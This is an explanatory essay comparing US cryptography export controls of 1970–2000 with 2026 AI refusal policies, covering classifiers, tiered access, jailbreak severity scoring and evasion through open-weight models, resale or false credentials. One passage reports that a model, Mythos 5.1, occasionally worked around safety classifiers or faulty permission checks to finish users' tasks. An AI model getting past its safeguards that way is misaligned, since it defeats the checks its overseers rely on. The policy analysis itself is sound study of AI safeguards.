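# Lessons from cryptography export controls for restricting dual-use knowledge in AI assistants

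## How cryptography was controlled and how AI assistants restrict answers

Cryptography is the practice of protecting information with codes. From the 1970s to 2000, the United States government tried to slow its spread abroad through export controls. These rules require government permission before goods, software or technical information go to foreign countries or foreign persons. The government was targeting foreign adversaries, but the rules also restricted university researchers, banks and software companies.

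AI companies face a related problem. Their assistants can now help with hacking and laboratory biology, and much of what they can explain in those fields is dual-use knowledge, which can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. A hospital's security team and the gang attacking the hospital may ask the same question. Each company therefore needs a refusal policy, a set of rules for which requests its assistant declines, limits or passes to another model. The cryptography controls lasted for decades before they were largely lifted, so we know a good deal about the burdens they imposed and whom they stopped.

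### Encryption, keys and munitions

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The method of scrambling, called the algorithm, can be public. The key is a string of bits (zeros and ones) that the algorithm uses. An outsider without the key can try every possible one, so longer keys take more work to find. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about a trillion. Each added bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key takes 2^16, or 65,536, times as much work to find. *Encryption Export Controls*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress last updated in January 2001, put the usual range at 40 to 128 bits. In older systems, both parties share one secret key. Public-key cryptography, which academics made public in the 1970s, lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret, and internet commerce depends on it.

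Before that decade, hardly anyone outside government bought cipher equipment. Diffie and Landau (2000) write in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that the postwar market was almost entirely military, and that officials legally classified all cryptography as munitions, whatever its function. Whitfield Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, and he and Landau both opposed the controls, but their account of the rules matches the one Congress received. While strong codes hide a country's own plans, weak codes abroad let its intelligence services read foreign traffic, which American agencies had come to rely on doing.

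Even mediocre encryption threatened that work. An intercept station has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth recording. If few people encrypt, the encrypted messages stand out and the station records them, but if many people do, its disks fill with material that nobody can sort. The agencies therefore had reason to worry about encryption in ordinary office software as well as enemy ciphers.

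### What counted as an export

Because cryptography was classified as a munition, an exporter needed an individual license from the State Department that named the product and the actual customer, and approval could take weeks or months. Licensing decisions also did not account for foreign availability, the extent to which a buyer could get the same product from sources outside the control's reach. For dual-use goods such as civilian aircraft and copying machines, the Commerce Department gave broader permissions by product type and destination, and it did consider foreign availability.

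The export rules covered much more than shipping a product. *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* (Hecker, 2000), a guide for open-source programmers, explains the Commerce Department's definitions using DES, the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard that the government adopted in 1977. A program that carried out DES was encryption software, a smart card that did so was an encryption commodity, and a spoken or written description of how DES works was encryption technology. The rules also covered technical help from Americans and programs that contained no encryption but had a built-in connection designed for someone else's encryption library.

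Posting code online also counted as an export. The rules exempted most software that authors gave away to the public, but not encryption software, and Hecker concluded that there was in effect no legal way to send encryption source code (the human-readable text of a program) abroad in electronic form. Printed books were exempt, so the same code was controlled on a diskette but not on paper.

The regulations also treated disclosure to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. The Congressional Research Service noted that a researcher could in principle face arms-control penalties for discussing new work at an American conference where foreigners were present.

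### A short chronology

The Congressional Research Service, Diffie and Landau and the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) between them give these dates:

- **1949:** Congress gave the executive branch broad authority to decide which products and technical data needed an export license.
- **Until 1996:** The State Department licensed most encryption as a munition under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), with advice from the National Security Agency (NSA).
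- **Late 1996:** President Clinton transferred commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and gave the Justice Department a vote on export policy.
- **September 1998:** The administration freed most exports of 56-bit products from individual licensing, subject to a one-time review.
- **January 14, 2000:** The Commerce Department stopped using key length as its main test and opened most of the world to retail products of any strength, again after a review.
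- **October 2000:** New regulations removed most of the remaining hurdles for 23 countries, including the members of the European Union.

The 1996 transfer of encryption export controls from the State Department to the Commerce Department changed less than it might seem. The staff who handled encryption moved too, and the President's order excluded foreign availability from export decisions.

Some requirements remained after the US government loosened its export controls. According to a 2005 version of Diffie and Landau's text, retail products needed a one-time government review, many sales to foreign governments needed a license, and anyone who posted open-source encryption code had to notify the Commerce Department. The general export permissions of 2000 also excluded seven countries that the US government listed as sponsors of terrorism.

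### Who wanted what

The NSA wanted foreign communications to stay readable. It first hoped for legal power over cryptographic research. Diffie and Landau argue that when it failed to get that power, the government found that export rules could slow the use of cryptography instead.

The FBI and the Justice Department had the narrower aim of ensuring that wiretaps still produced readable text. They favored key recovery, in which a third party holds a spare key that investigators can obtain. During the 1990s, officials increasingly defended the controls in public by pointing to terrorists, drug dealers and pedophiles. This weakened the government's coalition because its proposals drifted toward court-ordered surveillance of individuals, which did little for agencies that collected foreign traffic in bulk. Those agencies became less vocal in their support.

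Software firms wanted to sell one product in every market. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. A stronger edition for domestic customers was expensive to build and made it obvious to foreign buyers that theirs was weaker. Many firms shipped only what they could export, so Americans also got weaker products, even though no statute limited the use of encryption inside the United States.

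Banks needed strong encryption to move money, and they had built their systems around DES. According to the National Research Council, the NSA's announcement in the mid-1980s that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 caused immediate alarm about the cost of new equipment. Regulators later treated banks better than most. In May 1997 the Commerce Department said it would approve products of any key length if they were designed specifically for financial transactions.

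Academic cryptographers wanted to publish and lecture without asking permission. Under a voluntary compromise that began in 1980, they could send papers to the NSA before publication, and by 1996 the agency had asked for only a few changes. Civil liberties groups objected on principle to licensing, which they regarded as a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts divided on whether they were right. The groups also distrusted any plan that let the government decide who held spare decryption keys.

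### The layers of a refusal policy in 2026

A refusal policy works through several layers, and the AI company Anthropic has described its own for the Claude models in some detail.

The innermost layer is training. After a model has learned from a large body of text, further training shapes how it responds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report released with them in September, describes this stage as fitting the assistant's behavior to a published document called Claude's constitution. A model trained this way declines some requests on its own, but not reliably. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to harmful one-off requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also accepted claims of authorization that it could not verify more readily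 than Claude Opus 5. This is a weakness for dual-use questions because an impostor can claim to be a professional in one sentence.

Safety classifiers are separate AI systems that screen a model's requests and answers and block those they classify as risky. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered offensive hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competitor. Anthropic publicly acknowledged that the classifiers were too broad and would block some legitimate requests, because it had prioritized a fast and safe release over precision. It also reported that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about pathogens or exploits, so it is a poor indication of how often biologists were blocked.

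Under a fallback, the system passes a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, and tells the user it has done so. The user still gets an answer, though it may be worse. At Fable 5's launch, the fallback model was Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the reasoning was that the older model could not complete the high-risk tasks.

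Tiered access gives some users wider permissions according to who they are. Fable and Mythos, for example, are one underlying model with identical weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. Fable is open to everyone and has the full set of safeguards, while Mythos has some safeguards relaxed for people and organizations the company has vetted. The arrangement has continued through two upgrades. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) says organizations can apply for Mythos through a Cyber or a Life Sciences Verification Program. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) also describes the safeguards as the only difference between the two.

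The name "Mythos" covers more than one set of permissions. Under the June plan, cyberdefenders had the hacking safeguards lifted, while biologists would have the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but keep the hacking ones. Any business on Claude's Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.1 indirectly through Claude Security, a product that runs on the model and scans code for flaws.

The outermost layer is record-keeping. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its strongest models, including business customers' traffic. It said it would use the data only for safety purposes, such as spotting attacks spread across many requests and finding false positives. Customers objected, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) listed data retention among the complaints Anthropic had begun to address. Monitoring of the company's internal use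 also found a problem with no counterpart in the history of cryptography. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, Mythos 5.1 itself worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task.

### Where the two cases differ

Export controls on cryptography were backed by law. The Arms Export Control Act carried stringent criminal and civil penalties, and no court could review the decision to list an item as a munition. An AI company has terms of service, under which it can close an account, but the user can then try a competitor. The constitutional arguments against export controls also do not apply to a company's restrictions, because the First Amendment restrains the government and leaves a private firm free to decide what its product will say. Most refusals are still a company's own choice, but in June 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's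 models themselves over a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models returned with a new classifier.

A more important difference is that AI companies can keep control of their products after release. Once a copy of an encryption program reaches a foreign computer, as happened with the email program PGP, no regulator can recall it. An assistant such as Claude runs on machines its maker controls, so the company can log requests, refuse them, and change the rules for everyone at once. In August 2026, two months after launch, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). American exporters waited years for a comparable correction. However, an assistant's answer is as easy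 to copy as any other text, and an open-weight model, whose parameters the developer publishes for anyone to run or modify, can no more be recalled than PGP could.

Encryption and AI answers also differ in what they do. Encryption mostly protects people. It harmed American interests chiefly by stopping the government from listening in, and in 1996 a National Research Council committee that included many former officials still concluded that wider use would do more good than harm. That conclusion does not extend to AI answers in general. Finding flaws in source code is fairly similar to encryption, since defenders routinely need to do it, and Fable 5.1 permits it for all users. Help with making a chemical or biological weapon is unlike encryption because hardly anyone has a protective use for it, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training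 synthesize a known one. The cryptography record is therefore a better guide to computer security questions than to the most dangerous parts of chemistry and biology.

### Three questions for any restriction

Despite these differences, the same three questions apply to a licensing rule and to a refusal policy. The first is over-breadth, or how much harmless activity the restriction catches. The Commerce Department's rules covered a spoken explanation of DES, and Fable 5's first classifiers covered most of biology. The second is professional need, or whether people whose work depends on the restricted thing can get it, how quickly, and on what proof. An exporter under ITAR had to name the final customer, which a firm that sold through resellers often could not do. An AI company that verifies its users has to decide what a small laboratory or a freelance security researcher must show. The third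 is ease of evasion, or how easily a determined adversary could get the same thing another way, through a foreign supplier in 1995 or through a jailbreak or a rival model today.

Improving a restriction in one respect often makes it worse in another. Impostors can try to use any exception made for professionals. A wider block is harder to evade, but it also stops more legitimate work. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking than its predecessor, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin, which is the range of probably harmless requests that a classifier deliberately blocks to miss fewer harmful ones.

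## Testing whether a restriction can hold

A refusal policy helps only if it keeps knowledge from people who would misuse it, or at least delays them. Before writing any rules, the policy's author can check this by asking, for each group of likely misusers, where else they could get the same help, how much money, skill and time that would take, and how long the restriction would delay them. An intelligence service has alternatives that a lone fraudster lacks, so a rule that stops the fraudster may not even inconvenience the service.

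Officials rarely had to make this check for cryptography, because foreign availability did not matter under the munitions rules. The check is easier in hindsight. Records of the most famous leak, that of the email program PGP, are detailed enough to count the hours people spent getting around the rules.

### PGP leaves the country

Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer from outside the cryptographic world, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) in the first half of 1991. He had no funding and missed five mortgage payments. He hurried because a non-binding resolution in a Senate bill called for makers of communications equipment to let the government read encrypted messages, and he feared a binding law would follow. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a sworn statement for a lawsuit over the export rules, he explained that he gave the program away so it would spread widely before anyone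 could outlaw it.

Zimmermann (2001) describes the release of PGP in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*. On June 5, 1991, he sent the program to two friends. One posted it to Peacenet, an internet provider for political activists that was accessible worldwide. The other uploaded it to American bulletin boards and to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups, and labeled the Usenet copy "US only" at Zimmermann's request. The label was advice to readers and had little effect, though Zimmermann believed at the time that it controlled where Usenet sent the file.

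Volunteers in other countries soon offered to help. In September 1992, fifteen months after the first release, the group published PGP 2.0 in about ten languages, for DOS, several kinds of Unix, and Amiga and Atari home computers. The US Customs Service took an interest only after that. By then the program had developers in several countries, and no order against Zimmermann could have stopped their work.

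Customs suspected Zimmermann of breaking the arms export rules when PGP spread abroad. The Independent dates the investigation from 1993. In November 1994, officers stopped him at Dulles airport, near Washington, and questioned him without his lawyer. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that William Keane, an assistant US attorney in San Jose, announced on January 11, 1996 that he was dropping the case. The government had never charged Zimmermann, and it gave no reason for dropping the case. His lawyer, Dubois, told supporters not to read the decision as permission. He wrote in *Dubois' email followup to Zimmermann's reaction to the investigations end* that exporting cryptographic software was still illegal.

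The investigation may even have helped PGP. Zimmermann says in his *Author's preface to the book* (1995), written while he was still under investigation, that PGP's "forbidden" flavor made it more popular. He gives no download figures and was not neutral, but the press coverage was heavy.

The NSA had a different worry, if Zimmermann's account in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021) is accurate. Robert Morris Sr., who had retired from the agency, told him in 2004 that it had been particularly concerned about the published source code, which would show many people how to write strong public-key software themselves. Even if a government could track down every copy of one program, it has no way to take back a skill that thousands of programmers have learned.

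### The source code as a book

The controls exempted printed matter, and PGP's supporters used that exemption. In January 1995 the MIT Press asked the State Department to confirm that a book of PGP's source code fell outside the arms rules. It wrote again to say it would publish unless it got an answer within ten days, and no answer came. The book came out in March at $55, in a typeface that a scanner could read. Zimmermann heard informally that the State and Commerce Departments and the NSA could not agree on what to do about it.

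The full demonstration came in 1997 with PGP 5.0, whose source code filled 12 volumes and about 6,000 pages. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* describes how a Norwegian activist, Ståle Schumacher, and a few others bought the books in the United States and took them to Norway to scan. The company behind PGP also helped get a set abroad. Gene Hoffman, then its head of business development, recalls in *The History of Code is Free Speech* (2020) that the Commerce Department opened an inquiry into that shipment and, two weeks after meeting the company's lawyer, told him that selling a book was legal. Hoffman was writing more than twenty years later and confuses part of the chronology, so the two weeks may not be exact.

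Turning paper back into software was tedious. Financial Cryptography (2008) quotes the scanning project's own tally of more than 70 people and over 1,000 hours. In *Text Formatting in Literary Works* (1997), a volunteer using the pseudonym Antonomasia explains why it took so long. The recognition software was designed for ordinary prose, so it turned fragments of code into more familiar strings of letters, and it confused tabs with spaces. The publisher had printed checksums, short codes that reveal a mistyped line, but the software misread some of those too. The volunteers finished the proofreading at an informal computer security conference in August.

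While they worked, an illegal copy of PGP 5.0 was already on a server in the Netherlands. Someone willing to break American law had got it abroad almost immediately. The 1,000 hours of work produced a copy that companies and universities could use without worrying that it had been exported illegally, so the rule mainly delayed people who wanted to obey it.

Even that delay did not last. When version 5.5 appeared, two people scanned and corrected it in roughly 100 hours between Christmas and January 5. *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (Camphausen, 1998) relays an account by one of them, Teun Nijssen of Tilburg University. The publisher had switched to a clearer typeface, with visible marks for tabs and repeated spaces, and supplied a much better program for repairing scanning errors. An automatic feeder took about 10,000 sheets without jamming. On these figures, the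 labor per corrected page fell from about ten minutes to little more than one in under six months, while the rule stayed the same.

Businesses followed the volunteers. In March 1998 Network Associates, the American firm that had bought PGP, began selling a strong version overseas. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Network Associates Crafts Overseas Deal to Sell Encryption*, the Swiss company cnlab Software had built the product from the published source code and licensed it to Network Associates' European subsidiary.

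### Development moves offshore

A firm could also avoid the controls by writing its encryption in another country. RSA Data Security, a leading American maker of cryptographic software, set up a development center in Brisbane under Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had already written a free implementation of the protocol that secures web traffic. American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley* reports that the center's toolkit, based on their work, was the first RSA product available outside the United States that supported keys of any size. The Commerce Department approved the plan. *RSA's Australian deal* (Bellovin, 1999), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the approval required that no American technology or personnel go into making the product.

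Foreign companies also found an opportunity. Brokat, founded in Germany in 1994, offered German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. A committee advising the Commerce Department reported in 1998 that Brokat had 250 employees and half the European internet banking market, though encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. The banks' customers could keep their American browsers, because Brokat and Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British firm, sold software that added 128-bit encryption to a browser limited to 40 bits.

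### Counting foreign products

These cases come from Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, a George Washington University report that tried to measure foreign availability across the whole market. The team started from a database that a member's firm had kept since 1993. To update it, they posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. The updated database listed 805 products that incorporated encryption, from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 products from 29 countries in December 1997. The team found the additional 149 in three weeks, so the true number was probably much higher.

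The report needs reading with some care because Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of it, and two of its five authors worked for Network Associates, the owner of PGP. Its headline count of 805 products also includes weak ones. At least 167 used algorithms stronger than 56-bit DES, but many of the others offered DES, which American firms could by then export fairly freely. For a buyer who wanted something that the United States still restricted, 167 is the more relevant figure. That was still ample, since such a buyer needed only one good product.

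Seventeen years later, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*. They asked for submissions on a security blog and newsletter with over 250,000 readers, published a draft for correction, and then searched app stores, code repositories and published comparison lists. They counted 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44% were free and 34% were open source. The researchers call their total a lower bound and say they could easily have added more.

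Neither survey tested how well most of the products worked. Schneier and colleagues relied on marketing material to judge that foreign products were as good as American ones. Hoffman's team had slightly more evidence, because one of the firms involved had bought or downloaded a number of products over the years, but they reported only that quality was comparable on average. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had already warned in 1996 that some foreign products labeled as DES were less secure than claimed, and that customers had no way to tell.

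A count of products also leaves out how many people used them, and 805 products with a handful of users each would protect very little of the world's traffic. Schneier and colleagues say the 1999 survey showed that export limits did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world. A list of products can't show that, because it doesn't compare availability with what it would have been without controls.

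### The case that the controls worked

Diffie and Landau opposed the export controls, but wrote that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. They repeated the judgment in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, published in the journal of the American Mathematical Society. PGP, Brisbane and the 805 products all make the controls look futile, but this judgment deserves to be taken seriously because opponents of a rule have little reason to exaggerate how well it worked.

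They were measuring how much encryption people used, and most people use only what comes with their operating system, browser or telephone. Designers have to build security in from the start, because adding it to a finished system works badly. Most of the benefit is also lost unless nearly everyone has it. A few American companies supplied much of the world's software, so by keeping strong encryption out of their standard products, the government kept it out of most of the world's messages, even though enthusiasts could download it for free.

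PGP's history supports them. Anyone could get PGP in ten languages by 1992, but in 2000 Diffie and Landau still described the protected share of the world's communications as minuscule. The 1996 government study also supports them. Hoffman and colleagues report that it found American software still dominated world markets, and that the controls may have discouraged American producers from improving the security of general-purpose programs. The NSA had an interest in finding that foreign competition was weak. The finding about discouraged producers is harder to dismiss, since software firms were making the same complaint.

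It is harder to say how much of the delay the controls caused. Diffie and Landau say encryption was also rare because it was technically difficult to build into communications systems and needed heavy spending before it brought any return. For most of the forty years, there was also hardly any civilian demand for encryption. The claim that the controls caused the delay is most convincing for the 1990s, when the internet had created demand and a 1992 agreement offered quick export approval only for keys of up to 40 bits, which a personal computer of the time could break in a month or so. This suggests, but does not prove, that the controls delayed encryption in ordinary products by several years, which is a long time in software.

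### Who was delayed

The terrorists, drug dealers and pedophiles whom officials cited in public had a strong reason to install a free encryption program, and the controls could not have delayed them by more than the evening that took. Diffie and Landau say that most American interception was aimed at other countries, many of them friendly. The controls worked better for this purpose, which officials preferred not to discuss, because foreign companies and government offices often bought ordinary commercial equipment, which for years had weak encryption or none.

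Schneier and colleagues make a related argument against compulsory backdoors. They write that a legally required weakness in popular products mainly affects people who do not care enough to switch. Clever criminals switch easily, they argue, and careless ones make other mistakes that get them caught. The first claim fits what happened with PGP, but the second is only asserted and is probably too confident. Much crime is careless, and a measure that works only on careless criminals can still be worth having.

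Determination to get around a rule is also weak evidence of bad intent. Amnesty International used PGP to protect its people overseas, and other groups used it to protect witnesses who reported abuses in Guatemala, Burma and the Balkans. These users had as much reason as drug dealers to get around the controls.

A refusal policy that some people can evade can still reduce harms that grow with the number of people involved, but it is nearly useless against harms that one capable person with the right information can cause. Interception became harder when millions of people encrypted their messages, so deterring them helped even though anyone who looked could get PGP for free. Hacking includes both kinds of harm. Routine extortion grows with the number of people competent enough to attempt it, so discouraging the less committed would reduce it. But one capable group could cause a catastrophe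 with a single unknown flaw in widely used software. A policy that aims to prevent both should estimate separately how long it would delay each.

### Substitutes for a closed model

If a closed model refuses to help someone, they have several alternatives, and the most important is an open-weight model. The best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the strongest closed models. A restriction on a closed model therefore delays an attacker who can run an open-weight model by roughly that long, and perhaps less if the open-weight model is especially good at hacking.

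A lag of a few months can be more useful than the years that export controls may have gained. The NSA benefited from delay by reading more messages, but in computer security the benefit depends on what defenders do with the time. They can use the stronger model to find and fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable, and a flaw fixed in March is of little use to someone who gets the means to find it in June. The lag achieves very little if defenders cannot get access to the model or do not install the fixes.

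The developer of an open-weight model can also try to make it a worse substitute. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, which doubled its failure rate. But the previous model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed only about a sixth of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained. An attacker who switched from the old model to the filtered one still got a model that scored 48 points higher.

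Moonshot published the weights on November 4 (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). Since then, anyone with the skill and hardware has been able to train the model further, including on the material Moonshot left out. The test score does not show how much work that would take. The filter will keep slowing casual attackers for some time if the retraining takes a specialist team, but it may fail as the "US only" label did if one person can do it and post the result.

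Attackers are already using such substitutes. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, CyberScoop, November 2026). The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency found nothing new in the attacks except that they were faster, cheaper and more persistent, and it said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The harm from such attacks grows with their number, and the restrictions on closed models evidently did not keep it from growing. Nobody knows how much worse the autumn would have been without those restrictions, just as nobody knows how much encryption the world would have used in 1995 under free export.

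Resale causes AI companies much the same difficulty it caused exporters under the arms rules, who could not name the final customer when they sold through dealers. The company sees an account with a valid payment and perhaps a verified business behind it, but not who is typing. False credentials are a problem for any company that gives professionals wider permissions, because the permissions make a professional identity worth stealing or inventing. Both routes require money and carry some risk of discovery, which will deter some people but hardly affect a well-funded group.

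### Scoring a jailbreak

Unlike other forms of evasion, a jailbreak uses the restricted model itself, so an attacker who finds one does not have to wait for open models to catch up. A jailbreak may only get the model to explain something that is in every textbook, or it may turn the model into a capable assistant for almost any attack. Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), when it put Claude Fable 5 back into service after the export controls of June 2026.

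The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores.

| Axis | What the assessor asks | Lower scores | Higher scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Nothing beyond existing tools | Work at the level of an expert, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
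| Breadth | How many targets and kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | A great deal | Little, because the model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker learn the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or nearly so |

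Capability gain counts for more than the other scores, because a zero there ends the scoring and makes the whole finding CJS-0. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain score. If a jailbroken model produces ten supposed flaws and only an expert can pick out the two real ones, the attacker still has to supply the expertise. The total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise if, for instance, the company has no quick way to fix the problem or several jailbreaks combine into something worse.

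Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken an AI model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained something nobody else had, and the jailbreak would rate as severe. If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same output, the capability gain and the severity level are both zero, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

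This is the same idea as foreign availability. Export officials who considered foreign availability asked whether a buyer could get an equivalent product elsewhere, and the scale is used to judge whether an attacker could get an equivalent result elsewhere. Anthropic also applies the idea to its classifiers, which are meant to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, while letting it look for many of those they can find. Under the munitions rules, an exporter could be denied a license even after showing that a Swiss firm sold the same product.

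The Log4Shell comparison is easy because everyone agrees that scanners detect the flaw, but most cases will be less clear. An assessor can learn no more about rival models' abilities from a list of them than Hoffman's team, in the product surveys, could learn about a cipher from a marketing page. The assessor has to run the rival models on the same task, count how often they succeed, and note what it costs. An open model that finds a flaw once in fifty attempts is hardly an alternative for anyone but a patient attacker.

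Companies also have a financial incentive to favor this approach. Exporters argued for foreign availability because it let them sell more, and an AI company benefits in the same way from a scale that gives lower ratings to whatever its rivals already permit. Anthropic drew up its scale soon after the government had restricted its models because of a jailbreak. That does not make the reasoning wrong, but it is a good reason to let someone outside the company measure what the alternatives can do. If every company permits what its competitors' models can already do, one careless release could also lower the standard for all of them, even though each of the others made decisions that looked reasonable.

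### What a hosted service can do

Customs officers could have stopped PGP only as it left the country, and they were more than a year too late. A company that runs its model on its own machines has a new chance to stop misuse with every request. It can also log use and later search the logs for patterns that don't show in any single message. Anthropic lists this kind of offline monitoring among its safeguards. The company can close accounts too. A user may open or buy another, but each replacement takes time or money, and an attack that needs hundreds of requests gives the company hundreds of chances to detect it.

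People evading a restriction get better at it with practice, but the company can learn from their attempts too. Volunteers cut the labor of exporting PGP legally to about a tenth between the summer and winter of 1997, while the rule stayed the same. When someone reports a jailbreak, a company can retrain its classifiers and close the gap for every user at once, or widen the safety margin until it has a better fix. Anthropic has opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5. In principle, evasion can become harder over time, but that depends on the company finding new techniques faster than attackers do, and some jailbreaks exploit abilities that take a long time to fix.

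None of this covers an answer that a user has already copied, or anything that happens on another company's model. Logs can mislead for the same reason. If a company bans a group of attackers and then detects less misuse, the attackers may have given up or moved to an open-weight model that keeps no records for anyone to inspect. The company cannot tell which from its own data, so it needs reports from incident responders and agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre about which tools attackers are using.

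## Defining the restricted subject without blocking defenders

An author who expects a restriction to delay real attackers must still define what it covers. Naming the feared harm is easier than listing all the honest work that resembles it. The officials who wrote the export rules for encryption, and later for hacking tools, defined the restricted products by their technical capabilities. Harmless products had the same capabilities, so the officials had to add exceptions afterward.

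### The munitions wording

In the early 1990s the US Munitions List, the part of ITAR that names controlled items, covered cryptographic equipment and software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information or information systems". This definition set no minimum strength and did not depend on who the product was for, so it covered a word processor that could lock a document with a password as well as a cipher machine for a missile base.

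The same entry then listed exclusions, including cash machines and other banking equipment, software that decrypted only to run a copy-protected program, certain pay-television receivers, antivirus software, and products that only performed authentication. Authentication means checking who sent a message or whether anyone has altered it. A bank's computer can do this by combining the message with a secret key to produce a short code, which the receiving computer recalculates. If a thief has changed the payment amount, the two codes differ. The message stays readable, so an intelligence service that intercepts it can still read it.

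The authentication exclusion matched the government's actual worry, which was losing access to readable text. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs these controls, still leaves authentication, digital signatures and data integrity out of its definition of "cryptography for data confidentiality". But the old exclusion applied only if the product could not encrypt anything beyond what authentication required, so adding file encryption to an authentication product brought the whole product back under control.

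An exclusion of this kind could not have helped a web browser or an email program, because their honest users wanted the same secrecy that the government feared. The State Department eventually narrowed its list in a different way. ASRC Federal's *US Munitions List Category XIII* reproduces a 2013 version that keeps the phrase about secrecy but applies it to systems designed or adapted for military applications. According to Learn Export Compliance's *License Exception ENC and the Complications Around Encryption*, the entry now covers only five kinds of military or intelligence cryptography. The technical description hardly changed, so nearly all of the narrowing came from the added condition about what the system was built for.

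### Intrusion software

Computer security has faced a similar problem. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods, which each member controls under its own law. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2015), the trouble began in 2011, when the Wall Street Journal published a "Surveillance Catalog" of spyware industry products. Critics attacked France and the United Kingdom for letting companies sell such products to authoritarian governments, and both countries proposed additions to the Wassenaar lists. In December 2013 the 41 members agreed to control items related to "intrusion software".

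The 2013 text defined intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective countermeasures. The software also had to extract or change data, or alter the normal path of a program so that it ran instructions from outside. The drafters excluded debuggers, reverse-engineering tools and a few other products by name. The controls applied to products for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and to the technology for developing it, but not to intrusion software itself.

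A written or spoken explanation counted as "technology" here, as it did for DES, which made the last item very broad. Suppose a researcher in Texas discovers that a web page can make a browser run an attacker's code. To prove that the flaw is serious, she writes a demonstration that escapes the browser's sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the machine. The demonstration fits the definition because it defeats a protective countermeasure and runs outside instructions. On a plain reading, the explanation she emails to the browser's developers in Norway is then technology for developing intrusion software, and she needs a license to send it even though it would help them protect their users.

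Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019) point out in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* that the new category implicitly covered software vulnerabilities and exploits, which no one had regulated before. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to break into or take control of a system. Attackers and the people who test defenses both need exploits, and their code can be identical.

The US government proposed its version on May 20, 2015, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). It would have required exporters to get a license for every destination except Canada, and the government would generally have refused licenses for products that included or supported zero-day exploits. These exploits use flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, which are also the flaws that most urgently need reporting.

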